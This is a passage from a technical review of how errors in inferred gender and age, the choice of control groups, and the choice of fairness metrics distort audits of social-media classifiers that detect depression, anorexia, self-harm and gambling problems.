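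The estimated ages for the gambling group look wrong. The 20–29 and 40-or-over bands contain 98% of the group, which leaves 2% for teenagers and people in their thirties combined. The estimator probably put most people in their thirties into one of the neighbouring bands. Aragón and colleagues suggest that the older users may reflect the chronic nature of gambling problems, but that would not explain why the estimates put almost nobody in their thirties.

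### Whether agreement with surveys validates the estimates

Aragón and colleagues argue that their estimates are valid because they match known gender differences, with anorexia, depression and self-harm more common in women and gambling problems more common in men. The estimated differences are in the same direction as the known differences, but their sizes are harder to reconcile.

A survey compares rates in a population where women and men are about equally numerous. Reddit has more men, so even a condition that is twice as common in women could produce a group with as many men as women. A fair comparison has to take this into account:

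relative rate = (women ÷ men in the diagnostic group) ÷ (women ÷ men among the users it came from)

If the controls represent those users, the relative rate for depression is (58 ÷ 42) ÷ (13 ÷ 87), so women would be about nine times as likely as men to be in the depression group. Surveys typically find depression one and a half to two times as often in women as in men.

The answer depends heavily on the estimate of who uses Reddit. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* reports that 23% of American men and 12% of American women have used the site, so about a third of its American users are women. Those figures come from a period when 18% of adults used Reddit, as in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that the share had grown to 26% by 2025 and that men were still more likely to use it.

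| Condition | Women's rate relative to men's, using eRisk controls | Using Pew's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 32 | 6.1 |
| Self-harm | 13 | 4.1 |
| Depression | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Gambling | 0.45 | 0.19 |

With Pew's figures, the result for depression is much closer to the surveys, which suggests that the eRisk control groups have too few women or that the estimator misses many of the women in them. The true share of women could still be below a third, because Pew asked who had ever used Reddit, and the people who post often may be more heavily male. *Understanding who uses Reddit* cites an analysis of 1.2 million usernames from active subreddits in which 42% seemed masculine and only 9% feminine, though women might choose neutral usernames more often.

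The same paper shows that agreement with surveys can be misleading. The researchers profiled 19,685 Reddit users with a self-reported bipolar diagnosis and estimated that 52% of those whose gender they could infer were women. Bipolar disorder is about equally common in women and men, but only a third of Reddit users are women, so equal rates should produce a group that is about one third women. The researchers concluded that women with bipolar disorder were more likely than men with it to use Reddit or to disclose their diagnosis.

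Estimation errors may also have contributed. The paper's combined method correctly identified the gender of 97 of 100 hand-labelled users, but nearly all of those users had stated their gender in a tag such as "17f", compared with only 12% of the full group. For most of the others, the method used a language model that was correct for 84% of test users.

An estimator could even produce the expected pattern if it treated signs of illness as signs of being a woman. At the error rates implied by Yazdavar and colleagues' Twitter test, a depressed group and a control group that were each half women would appear to be about 69% and 56% women, because the lexicon mislabelled more of the depressed men. Researchers comparing these estimates with surveys would then mistake the false difference for confirmation.

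Aragón and colleagues checked some labels by hand. For each condition, they took the five users with the highest-confidence predictions for each gender. Two people judged the gender of these users from their posts, and their judgments matched 80% to 100% of the predictions for each condition. But these were the easiest cases, and the judges had only the same posts the estimator used. Even ten correct predictions out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74% among such users, and would provide little evidence about accuracy for less certain predictions. The researchers call for eRisk data with known labels.

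### Correcting an estimated share for known errors

If the estimator's error rates are known, researchers can correct the share of women that it reports. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Let *p* be the true share of women, *a* the share of women whom the estimator labels as men, and *b* the share of men whom it labels as women. The estimated share, *q*, is made up of correctly labelled women and mislabelled men:

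*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, and therefore *p* = (*q* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *b*)

The estimator that Aragón and colleagues used was right for 87.5% of PANDORA users. Suppose it mislabelled 12.5% of both women and men. The estimated 76% of women in the anorexia group then becomes

(0.76 − 0.125) ÷ (1 − 0.125 − 0.125) = 0.635 ÷ 0.75 = 85%

For the anorexia controls, however, the result is (0.09 − 0.125) ÷ 0.75, or about −5%, which is impossible. If the estimator mislabelled 12.5% of men, even a group with no women would appear to be 12.5% women. With 1,153 controls, chance cannot explain the 9% figure. The estimator must mislabel fewer than one in ten men in this control group, so its error rate cannot be 12.5% for both genders.

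The next table applies this assumption to all the groups, alongside the unequal error rates of Gjurković and colleagues' classifier.

| Group | Estimated women | Corrected, 12.5% errors for both | Corrected, 14.4% for women and 8.1% for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 76% | 85% | 88% |
| Anorexia controls | 9% | −5% | 1% |
| Depression | 58% | 61% | 64% |
| Depression controls | 13% | 1% | 6% |
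| Self-harm | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| Self-harm controls | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| Gambling | 9% | −5% | 1% |
| Gambling controls | 18% | 7% | 13% |

The unequal rates give results that are possible but not very plausible. Women would make up 1% of the anorexia controls, compared with about a third of American Reddit users. Women would also be about 27 times as likely as men to be in the depression group, which is further from the survey figures than before.

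The estimator could instead be missing a much larger share of the women among the controls than it missed in PANDORA. If a third of the anorexia controls were women and it never mislabelled a man, it would have to miss about three quarters of the women to produce the 9% estimate. That is a very high error rate, but women who post mainly in forums dominated by men may write more like the men there. Both explanations could also be partly true, with fewer women in the control groups than on Reddit as a whole and an estimator that misses many of them.

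The correction is just as sensitive to errors in the diagnostic group. If the estimator mislabelled half of the men with depression, as the Twitter lexicon seems to have done, and 13% of the women, the corrected share of women would be (0.58 − 0.50) ÷ 0.37, or 22%, rather than 64%. The Twitter rates probably do not hold on Reddit, because they would make the corrected shares of women among controls negative. But the example shows that error rates from another dataset are not enough to determine even whether most of the depression group are women.

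Correcting the age shares requires even more information, because each user can be assigned to any of three wrong age bands, and the weighted F1 that Aragón and colleagues report for age does not distinguish between these errors.

### Age- and gender-matched controls

Researchers can remove much of the shortcut by choosing controls who resemble the diagnostic group. *From ADHD to SAD* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015) did this for Twitter users with ten conditions, ranging from PTSD (403 users) and depression (393) to seasonal affective disorder (100), a depression that returns at the same time each year. One researcher read every self-reported diagnosis to exclude jokes and quotations.

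They used Sap and colleagues' lexica to estimate the age and gender of each user with a condition and of a large pool of people who had tweeted in English during two weeks in early 2014. They then matched each user with a condition to the person in the pool who was closest in estimated age and gender, without using anyone twice. Earlier studies had mostly used random controls, which made it hard to distinguish the language of PTSD, for example, from the language of people older than the average Twitter user.

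After matching, the dataset contains as many controls as cases at each estimated age and for each estimated gender, so inferring either one does not help a model distinguish cases from controls. The base rate is therefore 50% for both estimated women and estimated men. In the unmatched anorexia collection from eRisk, about half of the users labelled as women have the condition, compared with 3% of those labelled as men.

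Most of Coppersmith and colleagues' classifiers still worked on the matched data. At a false positive rate of 10%, they detected 85% of users with anxiety, 76% with eating disorders, 55% with PTSD and 48% with depression, but only 5% with seasonal affective disorder. (The paper calls these figures precision but plots them as the share of cases found.) Most of the conditions therefore seem to be associated with differences in language that age and gender don't explain, to the extent that the matching succeeded.

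*CLPsych 2015 Shared Task* (Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset of 477 Twitter users with depression and 396 with PTSD, each with a control matched in the same way. Teams had to distinguish users with depression from controls, users with PTSD from controls, and users with depression from those with PTSD.

Matching users with controls does not remove the age difference between the depression and PTSD groups. Suppose the users with depression have an average estimated age of 21 and those with PTSD an average of 32. Each group's controls will have the same average age as the group, so age won't help distinguish the group from its controls. But the 11-year difference remains when the two conditions are compared directly, and a model trained to distinguish them could still tend to label older users' symptoms as PTSD and younger users' symptoms as depression.

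To remove this difference, the organisers would have had to match users with depression directly to users with PTSD of the same age and gender. They would then have lost many users who had no match, probably including many of the youngest with depression and the oldest with PTSD. The ten-condition study had the same problem when it compared conditions. Coppersmith and colleagues note that they had not matched those groups, and that age and gender probably influenced which conditions appeared to have similar language.

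Equal numbers of cases and controls also make a classifier look more precise than it would be in use. The shared task's organisers estimate that false alarms would be 7 to 15 times as frequent in the general population as in their test data. They also expect that some of their controls had depression or PTSD without saying so, and they did not try to remove these users.

### How errors in the estimates affect the matching

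The estimated ages within the ten-condition study's pairs were almost identical, but the true ages may have differed. Likewise, two people with the same estimated gender may have had different true genders.

If researchers match 1,000 hypothetical cases, 900 of them women, with 1,000 controls from a Twitter pool that is 31.5% women, errors in estimated gender can leave the groups unbalanced. Suppose the estimator mislabels 14.4% of women and 8.1% of men in both the cases and the pool. It will label about 78% of the cases as women, and the researchers will choose controls with the same estimated share. But because the pool has so many men, 17% of the people labelled as women in it are men, compared with only 1% among the cases. The matched controls will therefore include about 660 women. The two groups will have the same estimated share of women, but their true shares will differ by 24 percentage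 points. A classifier that recognises women's writing better than the estimator does could still use part of that difference as a shortcut for telling cases from controls.

The errors can be worse if the condition changes the estimates. Depression, for example, may lower people's estimated ages because they write "I" more often. A depressed 35-year-old whose estimated age is 30 may be matched with a control who really is 30. The controls would then be younger than the cases, and the classifier could learn to associate signs of older age with depression.

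Such matching can also hide real signs of illness. Some controls have a low estimated age because they, like users with depression, write "I" unusually often. Matching them with these users makes the two groups more alike in one of the features researchers want to study, so a test on the matched data may understate how much depression changes the way people write.

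## Tests of classifiers on groups whose gender or age was inferred

Matched controls weaken the age and gender shortcut, but a subgroup audit is needed to show whether the finished classifier makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Such an audit measures the classifier's performance separately for each group of test users. Three fairly detailed audits have used estimated gender or age. They covered depression on Twitter, anorexia in Spanish tweets, and several conditions on Reddit, and their results differ on which gender the classifiers serve better.

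### Depression on Twitter, by gender and race

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) audited depression classifiers on two Twitter datasets built from self-reported diagnoses in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*. The first, CLPSYCH, comes from the 2015 shared task. After they dropped users with fewer than 100 tweets, it had 475 users with depression and 475 controls, matched by estimated age and gender. The second, MULTITASK, combines part of CLPSYCH with similar collections and has 1,400 users with depression and 1,400 controls.

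The researchers estimated gender and race from the words in the tweets, using models that had correctly predicted gender for 83.3% of test users and race for 82.3%. For the main results, they kept only users whose gender and race the models predicted with more than 95% confidence. Few of these users were Black, Asian or Hispanic, so the researchers merged these groups into one category, people of colour.

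Aguirre and colleagues first checked whether the two datasets resemble the population they are supposed to represent. In two US surveys, depression was almost 1.9 times as common in women as in men. If women and men use Twitter equally, as the researchers assume, about 65% of Twitter users with depression should be women. Both datasets had a higher share of women than that, too many White users and too few Hispanic users. The training part of CLPSYCH had no Hispanic men. But when the researchers estimated gender and race from names, which they obtained for 622 CLPSYCH users, women and White users were under-represented and men and Black users were over-represented. Only the shortage of Hispanic users appeared with every method.

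The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, word embeddings, LIWC categories and 50 topics. Aguirre and colleagues trained it 100 times, each time on a new random sample of the training users, and averaged the F1 scores. The last two columns of the table show the results of changing the mix of users in MULTITASK.

| | CLPSYCH | MULTITASK | MULTITASK, matched to a survey | MULTITASK, equal groups |
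|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, F1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour, F1 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men, F1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour, F1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

In MULTITASK, White women and White men score almost the same, but among people of colour, women score 0.91 and men 0.45. An audit of only White users, or of a sample with a large White majority, would therefore show almost no gender gap.

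In CLPSYCH the gap is reversed, with 0.41 for women of colour and 0.76 for men of colour. MULTITASK contains many of the same users, and the researchers used the same method on both, so the gaps are more likely to come from the small size of the groups than from a stable difference in how depression shows in their tweets. The paper gives a narrow margin of ±0.035 for men of colour in CLPSYCH, but its width suggests that it describes the average of the 100 runs. If so, the score in a single run typically differed from that average by about 0.18. Retraining also doesn't show how the score would change with different test users.

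If half of a group has depression, flagging everyone in it gives an F1 of 0.67. The F1 for men of colour in MULTITASK was only 0.45, so either the classifier did worse than flagging everyone, or few of these men had the depression label. Matching had evened out the base rates of depression by estimated gender, but not by race.

Aguirre and colleagues produced three sets of results, of which the main set is the most unequal. For the second, they kept all users and split each person's tweets in two, estimating gender and race from one half and depression from the other. For the third, they inferred gender and race from users' names. People of colour still tended to score lower than White users, but the gaps were smaller. Some of the inequality in the table may therefore come from keeping only users whose writing is most typical of their group, according to the estimator.

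### More data, balanced data and first-person pronouns

A shortage of training examples cannot fully explain the classifier's lower scores for people of colour. Aguirre and colleagues tested this by training on equal numbers of users from each group and gradually adding more, with 25 training runs at each size. With equal numbers from every group, the classifier still made more errors about people of colour. Scores for all groups improved as the data grew. Those for people of colour kept rising even after the researchers had run out of users of colour and were adding only White ones, so some of what the classifier learns carries over between groups.

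They then changed the mix of users in MULTITASK, either to match the depression rates in a national survey or to make all groups the same size. Matching the second survey instead gave almost the same results. With equal-sized groups, the equal opportunity gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.12, but the equalized odds gap fell only from 0.13 to 0.12, which is within its margin of error. The paper describes this as a considerable improvement on both fairness measures. It is also unclear which equal opportunity gap shrank, because the paper describes the measure as comparing false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues' criterion compares true positive rates.

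Making the groups equal in size also did little for the worst-served group, men of colour, whose score rose only from 0.45 to 0.48. Scores fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for White women and from 0.83 to 0.68 for White men. Equalising the groups probably meant discarding most of the White users, and the learning curves show that a smaller training set lowers scores for every group. The survey-matched version scored higher for men of colour, at 0.56, and lowered the other groups' scores less. A clinic would have little reason to choose the equal-sized version, even though it does best on both fairness measures.

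The researchers also checked whether first-person pronouns such as "I" and "we", which earlier work had linked to depression, are a sign of it in every group. They measured the share of each user's tweets that contained one. In CLPSYCH, people of colour with depression used these pronouns no more than controls of colour, and in MULTITASK the same was true of men of colour. Women generally used them more than men, with or without depression, so a classifier that relies on pronouns could confuse being a woman with being depressed.

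Other signs were just as uneven across groups and datasets. Swearing and angry words separated cases from controls only among White users in MULTITASK, and in no group in CLPSYCH. Anxious words separated them in all groups in MULTITASK, but only among men in CLPSYCH.

Pronouns could explain the two worst scores in the table, since they failed as evidence for women of colour in CLPSYCH and for men of colour in MULTITASK. But they also failed for men of colour in CLPSYCH, who scored 0.76, so the classifier must have used other evidence for that group. Changing the features did not help much either. A CLPSYCH classifier that used only LIWC categories had the smallest equalized odds gap, 0.17, but also the lowest accuracy, and women of colour still scored lowest, at 0.45.

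### Anorexia in Spanish tweets

In *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023) studied 503 Twitter users who wrote in Spanish. An earlier project had searched for phrases common in eating disorder communities, and five psychologists and psychiatrists had then judged from translated tweets which users showed signs of anorexia. The controls were random users and people who used the same vocabulary but whom the clinicians judged not to have anorexia. The researchers inferred gender with M3, an estimator that uses names, biographies and profile pictures and had an average accuracy of 84% on a hand-labelled sample.

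| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 127 | 50 |
| Control | 157 | 169 |

The researchers trained several common kinds of classifier on about 100 features of each user's language and behaviour, using four fifths of the users for training and the rest for testing, in rotation. All the classifiers did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of cases and controls classified correctly) above 87%, but all did worse for women. In the paper's main result, the false negative rate was 0.082 for women and 0.005 for men. The researchers had expected the opposite because women made up 72% of the cases.

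The gap is small in numbers of people. A rate of 0.082 means about 10 of the 127 women, and 0.005 means a quarter of one man. A single test of 50 men could not give 0.005, because missing one man would give 0.02, so the figure may be an average over several classifiers. If ten misses fell at random among the 177 cases, all ten would be women about 3% of the time. This is some evidence of a real difference, but most of that evidence would disappear if two or three men had been missed.

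Solans Noguero and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap. The first, training a separate classifier for each gender, worsened results for women. The gap was widest with small neural networks, whose balanced accuracy was 0.913 for men and 0.844 for women. Including men in the training data had evidently improved results for women, much as the extra White users had improved them for people of colour in CLPSYCH.

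They then applied three standard corrections to the fairest of the shared classifiers, a logistic regression. Reweighting weights the training examples so that gender and diagnosis look unrelated. A disparate impact remover alters the features to make the groups more alike, and calibrated equalized odds adjusts the predictions after training. The uncorrected classifier's false negative rates were 0.136 for women and 0.012 for men, which differ noticeably from the headline figures. Reweighting lowered the rate for women to 0.111 and raised it for men to 0.040. The disparate impact remover raised both rates slightly, and calibrated equalized odds changed nothing.

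### Whose errors the anorexia figures count

The mitigation results also cast doubt on what these rates measure. For each gender, the paper gives the classifier's accuracy, false negative rate and F1. The accuracy fixes the total number of errors, the false negative rate fixes how many people in the positive class the classifier recognised, and together they determine F1:

F1 = 2 × recognised ÷ (2 × recognised + all errors)

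The paper reports an F1 of 0.968 for men, which is close to the value expected if the controls are the positive class. An accuracy of 0.948 among 219 men means 11.4 errors on average. If the positive class is the controls, the classifier recognised 98.8% of 169 men, or 167, and F1 should be (2 × 167) ÷ (2 × 167 + 11.4) = 0.967. If the positive class is anorexia, the classifier recognised 98.8% of 50 men, or 49.4, and F1 should be (2 × 49.4) ÷ (2 × 49.4 + 11.4) = 0.90.

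| | Reported F1 | F1 if "positive" means anorexia | F1 if "positive" means control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, uncorrected | 0.820 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Men, uncorrected | 0.968 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Women, reweighted | 0.827 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Men, reweighted | 0.956 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The figures for the disparate impact remover fit the last column equally well. The paper describes its accuracy as balanced, but treating it as balanced accuracy gives an F1 of 0.86 for men before correction, with anorexia as the positive class, which is a worse match. Fairness software often treats the favourable outcome, here being healthy, as the positive class, which may explain the swap.

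If so, the "false negatives" in the mitigation results are healthy users whom the classifier flagged. It wrongly flagged roughly 21 of the 157 control women (14%) and 2 of the 169 control men (1%). The accuracy figures then imply that it missed about 37 of the 127 women with anorexia (29%) and 9 of the 50 men with anorexia (19%). Both error rates would still be higher for women, but only the gap in false alarms would be large and well supported. With only 50 men in the anorexia group, the difference in missed cases could easily be due to chance.

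The headline rates may have the same problem. Among the controls, 0.082 and 0.005 correspond to about 13 women and one man, whereas 0.005 of the male cases would be a quarter of a man. Solans Noguero and colleagues describe all these figures as missed cases, and only their code or raw predictions could show whether that is correct.

They suggest that the gap arises because women talk openly about diets and food whether or not they are ill, while men seldom do unless something is wrong. If so, healthy women's tweets would be harder to tell apart from those of women with anorexia than healthy men's tweets would be from those of men with anorexia. That would explain false alarms at least as well as misses.

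The feature analysis gives this idea only partial support. The researchers ranked the features by repeatedly training a model and discarding the least useful one. First-person singular pronouns and the share of tweets about anorexia came first and second for both genders. Work, feelings and exercise also ranked near the top for women, and anxiety, disgust and food for men. The researchers concluded that biological processes and suicide risk factors mattered more for men, and age, emotions and personal concerns more for women. This conclusion comes from averaging over whole families of features, but the biological feature is in the top ten only for women.

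The labels could also be part of the reason. Four of the five clinicians matched the final majority label more closely for men than for women. Pairs of clinicians also agreed slightly more about men, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.841, versus 0.807 for women. If the labels for women contain more mistakes, a classifier will seem to do worse on women even when its predictions are equally good for both groups.

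### Systems submitted to eRisk

Aragón and colleagues used predictions that teams had submitted to eRisk instead of training their own classifier, so they could test many systems at once. The organisers gave them predictions for one edition of the anorexia task, one of the gambling task and several of the self-harm task. The paper does not give the years of these editions, and it has no results for depression, the condition that researchers study most.

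They applied their gender and age estimators to the users in each diagnostic group and computed every system's F1 for each subgroup. The systems scored higher on women for anorexia and self-harm, often by a wide margin, and higher on men for gambling. The results by age were less uniform. The systems did best on users with an estimated age below 30 for anorexia and self-harm, and on those in their twenties and thirties for gambling. Older users were generally the hardest to detect. The paper presents these results only in charts, so the size of the typical gap is hard to judge.

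Aragón and colleagues think the systems learned most about whichever group supplied most of the cases. They estimate that women are the majority in the anorexia and self-harm groups and men in the gambling group, which fits the direction of all three gaps. They also point out that a detector with these gaps would tend to miss the same people that doctors miss.

The agreement among systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams on a given task trained on the same data and the audit scored them on the same users with the same estimated genders. Any peculiarity of those users or labels therefore affects every system alike. Some subgroups were also tiny. By the paper's estimates, all the editions together included about 32 men with anorexia, and the audit covered only one edition. Fewer than about ten gambling users were in the 30–39 band, so the good result for that band is nearly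 worthless.

F1 is also a problematic measure here because it depends on false alarms, which are controls wrongly classified as cases. Aragón and colleagues estimated gender and age only for the diagnostic groups in this test, and they do not say how they counted false alarms for each gender. If they counted the false alarms from all controls against each gender, the gender with fewer cases would score lower even if the systems found the same share of cases in each gender.

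### Why the two anorexia results conflict

For anorexia, classifiers did better on men in the audit of Spanish tweets and better on women in the audit of eRisk, though the two datasets differ in almost every respect.

| | Solans Noguero and colleagues | Aragón and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language and platform | Spanish, Twitter | English, Reddit |
| Basis of the anorexia label | Clinicians' reading of tweets | Self-reported diagnosis |
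| Basis of the gender label | Name, biography, picture | Words in posts |
| Estimated women among cases | 72% | 76% |
| Estimated women among controls | 48% | 9% |
| Main measures | False negative rate, balanced accuracy | F1 |
| Higher scores for | Men | Women |

The controls seem the most likely cause. Flagging everyone who writes like a woman works fairly well on the eRisk collection, and systems that learned this shortcut would find women with anorexia and miss men. In the Spanish data, the same rule would flag 48% of the controls, so it would help classifiers much less. Those classifiers also had to distinguish women with anorexia from people who used the same vocabulary without being ill. If most of those people were women, the task was harder for women. One could test this explanation by removing men from the eRisk controls until the gender shares match those of the Spanish controls,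 then retraining some of the systems.

Differences in the measures may explain much of the rest. If the Spanish rates describe false alarms, the two results are partly compatible. A classifier that flags women for anorexia more readily will find more of the women who have it and also flag more of those who do not. The eRisk audit could detect only the first effect because it did not split the controls by gender, while the Spanish figures would mainly show the second. The implied miss rates of 29% for women and 19% for men do not fit this explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

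The gender estimators could distort both audits. On Reddit, the gender label came from the same posts that the systems analysed. The people labelled as women were therefore those who write most like typical women, and a system relying on that style would find them easily. Women with a less typical style would be labelled as men, and the system would probably miss them too. The estimator's mistakes may also depend on personality. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that a gender classifier tested on PANDORA mislabelled outgoing men more often than reserved ones, and Aragón and colleagues estimate that eRisk users with anorexia are less outgoing than controls. M3 avoids the problem of shared text but also makes mistakes. If it mislabelled 16% of both women and men, about 23 of the 50 "men" with anorexia in the Spanish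 data would be women.

Language and platform are harder to assess because nobody has varied them while holding the rest constant. Platform clearly matters to classifiers in general. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) found that four models did much better on a dataset from Kaggle, a data-sharing site, than on posts from Reddit or Twitter. Their AUC was only 0.60 to 0.63 for depression on Reddit and 0.52 to 0.54, barely above chance, for stress on Twitter. These results make platform a plausible cause, but they cover all users combined, so they don't show that it affects women and men differently. In Spanish, adjectives and some other words often reveal the writer's gender, which might make gender easier for a classifier to detect. But that would strengthen the shortcut, which the Spanish results seem to lack.

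Both results also rest on few men, 50 in one dataset and at most about 32 in the other. Evidence from a related task gives some support to the eRisk result. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) used posts by 146,883 users of known gender on TalkLife, a platform for sharing emotional experiences. But recognising the mood of a single post is a different problem from recognising anorexia in a year of posts.

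### Smaller tests, and the lack of tests by age

Few other audits exist. Solans Noguero and colleagues cite a 2020 review of 52 articles on language processing in mental health, none of which reported results by demographic group. Most work since then has concerned gender and depression. For example, *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender* (Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues, 2021) used data from Reddit users whose gender was known.

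*The Role of Gender* (Gierschmann, 2024), a master's thesis, tested models that detect symptoms of depression in single sentences. The sentences came from BDI-Sen, a dataset built from the posts of 20 eRisk users. All 20 had mentioned their gender, so Gierschmann did not need an estimator to infer it. The 9 women had written 337 of the sentences with symptoms and the 11 men 212, but a language model trained on the original data did better on the men, with an F1 of 0.816 against 0.713 for the women.

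The test set had sentences from only eight users, which makes this closer to a case study than a measurement. The training data also probably included some of these users' sentences. The gender difference in false positives reversed when the set-up changed. The first model produced more false positives for women, but another model, trained to recognise six broad categories of symptoms and tested on each part of the data in turn, had a false positive rate 2.7 times as high for men as for women.

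Gierschmann tried to reduce the gender bias of that second model by adding training sentences for whichever gender had fewer. Replacing words with synonyms hardly changed the ratio of false positive rates, which fell to 2.6, and lowered the F1 for men from 0.627 to 0.491. Translating sentences into another language and back lowered the ratio to 2.0 without reducing overall F1. Repeating existing sentences lowered the ratio most, to 1.5, but overall F1 fell from 0.613 to 0.582. Hardly any of the changes for individual categories were statistically significant, and several biases switched from one gender to the other.

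The thesis also describes an audit of D-Vlog, a collection of 961 YouTube videos by people with and without depression. The classifiers, which used voices and faces instead of text, also did better on men, although the collection had about twice as many women. The auditors suspected that this was because all videos had been cut to the same length during data preparation, which removed more of what the women said. In all three datasets, D-Vlog, the Spanish tweets and BDI-Sen, women got worse results even though they made up most of the material.

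George, Kavitha and Kumar (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Depression Detection on Social Media Using BERT*, report a more successful remedy. They took posts from gender-specific Reddit forums, used a Mistral language model to infer each user's gender, and kept only the users with high-confidence inferences. They built a balanced dataset of women and men with and without depression, and trained a version of BERT that received the inferred gender as an extra input. According to the paper, this reduced the gender gap without any loss of accuracy. However, the balancing removed any difference in depression rates between women and men, and the confidence filter removed people whose gender is hard to infer. Both difficulties would return in an ordinary sample of Reddit users.

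Age has received far less attention. Of these audits, only the eRisk one compares age groups, and it relies on a weak age estimator and very few older users. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) cites evidence that language models detect depression better at some ages than others, but that evidence comes from speech. Existing data would allow more tests. CLPSYCH and MULTITASK come with an estimated age for every user, and M3 supplied an age group for the users in the Spanish anorexia data, but the audits that used these datasets don't report their classifiers' errors by age.

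## How the choice of measure and errors in group labels change the result

Classifiers did better on women with anorexia in the eRisk audit, but better on men in the Spanish audit. The choice of measure may explain some of this disagreement. F1, the only measure in the eRisk audit, can differ widely between women and men even when a classifier has the same error rates for both. Errors in group labels can also hide a real gap or create a false one.

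### F1 and the number of controls

Suppose a group has *P* users with the condition and *N* controls, and a classifier has a true positive rate of *t* and a false positive rate of *f*. It finds *tP* of the users with the condition, misses (1 − *t*)*P* and wrongly flags *fN* controls. The formula for F1 then becomes:

F1 = 2*tP* ÷ (2*tP* + (1 − *t*)*P* + *fN*) = 2*t* ÷ (1 + *t* + *f* × *N*/*P*)

The last term contains *N*/*P*, the number of controls per case, which does not depend on how good the classifier is. Aragón and colleagues estimate that the eRisk anorexia collection has about 102 women and 32 men with anorexia, and 104 women and 1,049 men among the controls. That is about one control per case for women and 33 for men.

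Take an invented classifier that finds 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the controls, among women and men alike. Its F1 depends on which controls one counts:

| Controls counted | Anorexia, women | Anorexia, men | Self-harm, women | Self-harm, men | Gambling, women | Gambling, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Same gender only | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
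| All, for both genders | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.57 |

When the calculation includes controls, women score higher for anorexia and self-harm, and men score higher for gambling. All three gaps in the eRisk audit are in these directions, so systems with equal error rates for women and men could have produced the same pattern.

Aragón and colleagues do not say which controls they counted, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. If they counted none, F1 is 2*t* ÷ (1 + *t*), where *t* is the true positive rate, and a higher F1 means that a system found more of the cases. If they counted any, readers cannot treat the gaps as differences in detection. Publishing each system's true positive rate for estimated women and men would settle the question and require no new labels.

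An F1 gap of this kind still matters to a clinician because it reflects how often the classifier's flags are correct. With same-gender controls, 94% of the women whom the invented classifier flags for anorexia have it, compared with 33% of the men. But both figures depend on how many controls the organisers collected. Equalising F1 would also be a poor goal. To match the women's F1 of 0.86 while still finding 80% of the men with anorexia, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 2 of the 1,049 male controls, instead of 52. If a developer raised the threshold for men to achieve this, the classifier would miss more of the men who are ill.

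The Spanish Twitter data are less lopsided, with 1.2 controls per case for women and 3.4 for men. On these data, the invented classifier would have an F1 of 0.86 for women and 0.81 for men. The paper's figures suggest, however, that its software treated the controls as the positive class, which would change these scores to 0.90 for women and 0.95 for men. The reported F1 scores were 0.820 for women and 0.968 for men, so base rates could explain perhaps a third of the reported gap.

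### Differences and ratios

The same two error rates can lead to different conclusions about fairness, depending on whether one takes their difference or their ratio. The table shows the false negative rates that Solans Noguero and colleagues report for their main classifier before and after two corrections.

| | Women | Men | Difference | Women's rate ÷ men's | Ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
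| Uncorrected | 0.136 | 0.012 | 0.124 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.154 | 0.017 | 0.137 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Reweighting | 0.111 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Reweighting narrows the gap on every measure. The disparate impact remover widens the gap when it is measured as a difference but narrows it when it is measured as a ratio, although the ratio reported in the paper shows it widening. The reported ratio is probably an average over five test subsets. Each subset has only about 10 men with anorexia and 34 male controls, so a single error can change its ratio greatly, and the ratio is undefined for a subset with no errors on men.

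The paper also describes the women's rate as about twice the men's for most models, but its headline rates, 0.082 and 0.005, differ by a factor of 16. When one rate is close to zero, it is safer to quote the difference between the rates than their ratio.

### One name for several quantities

Papers are also hard to compare because researchers use the same names for different measures. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari test models on transcripts of clinical interviews and define "equalized odds" as one minus the difference in true positive rates between groups. A perfectly fair classifier therefore scores 1, whereas it scores 0 in Aguirre and colleagues' audit. Junias and colleagues' definition also leaves out false positives, so it measures equal opportunity instead.

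Because of this omission, a model can score well while wrongly flagging many people who do not have depression. In one test, GPT-4o-mini got a perfect score of 1.00 because it found 76% of both the women and the men with depression. Its balanced accuracy was 0.77 for women and 0.69 for men, which implies that it wrongly flagged 22% of the women without depression and 38% of the men. Equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires these two rates to be equal, but they differ by 16 points. Another model, trained with a penalty for unequal performance, scored 0.96. It found 81% of the women with depression and 77% of the men, but it also flagged nearly two thirds of the people without depression.

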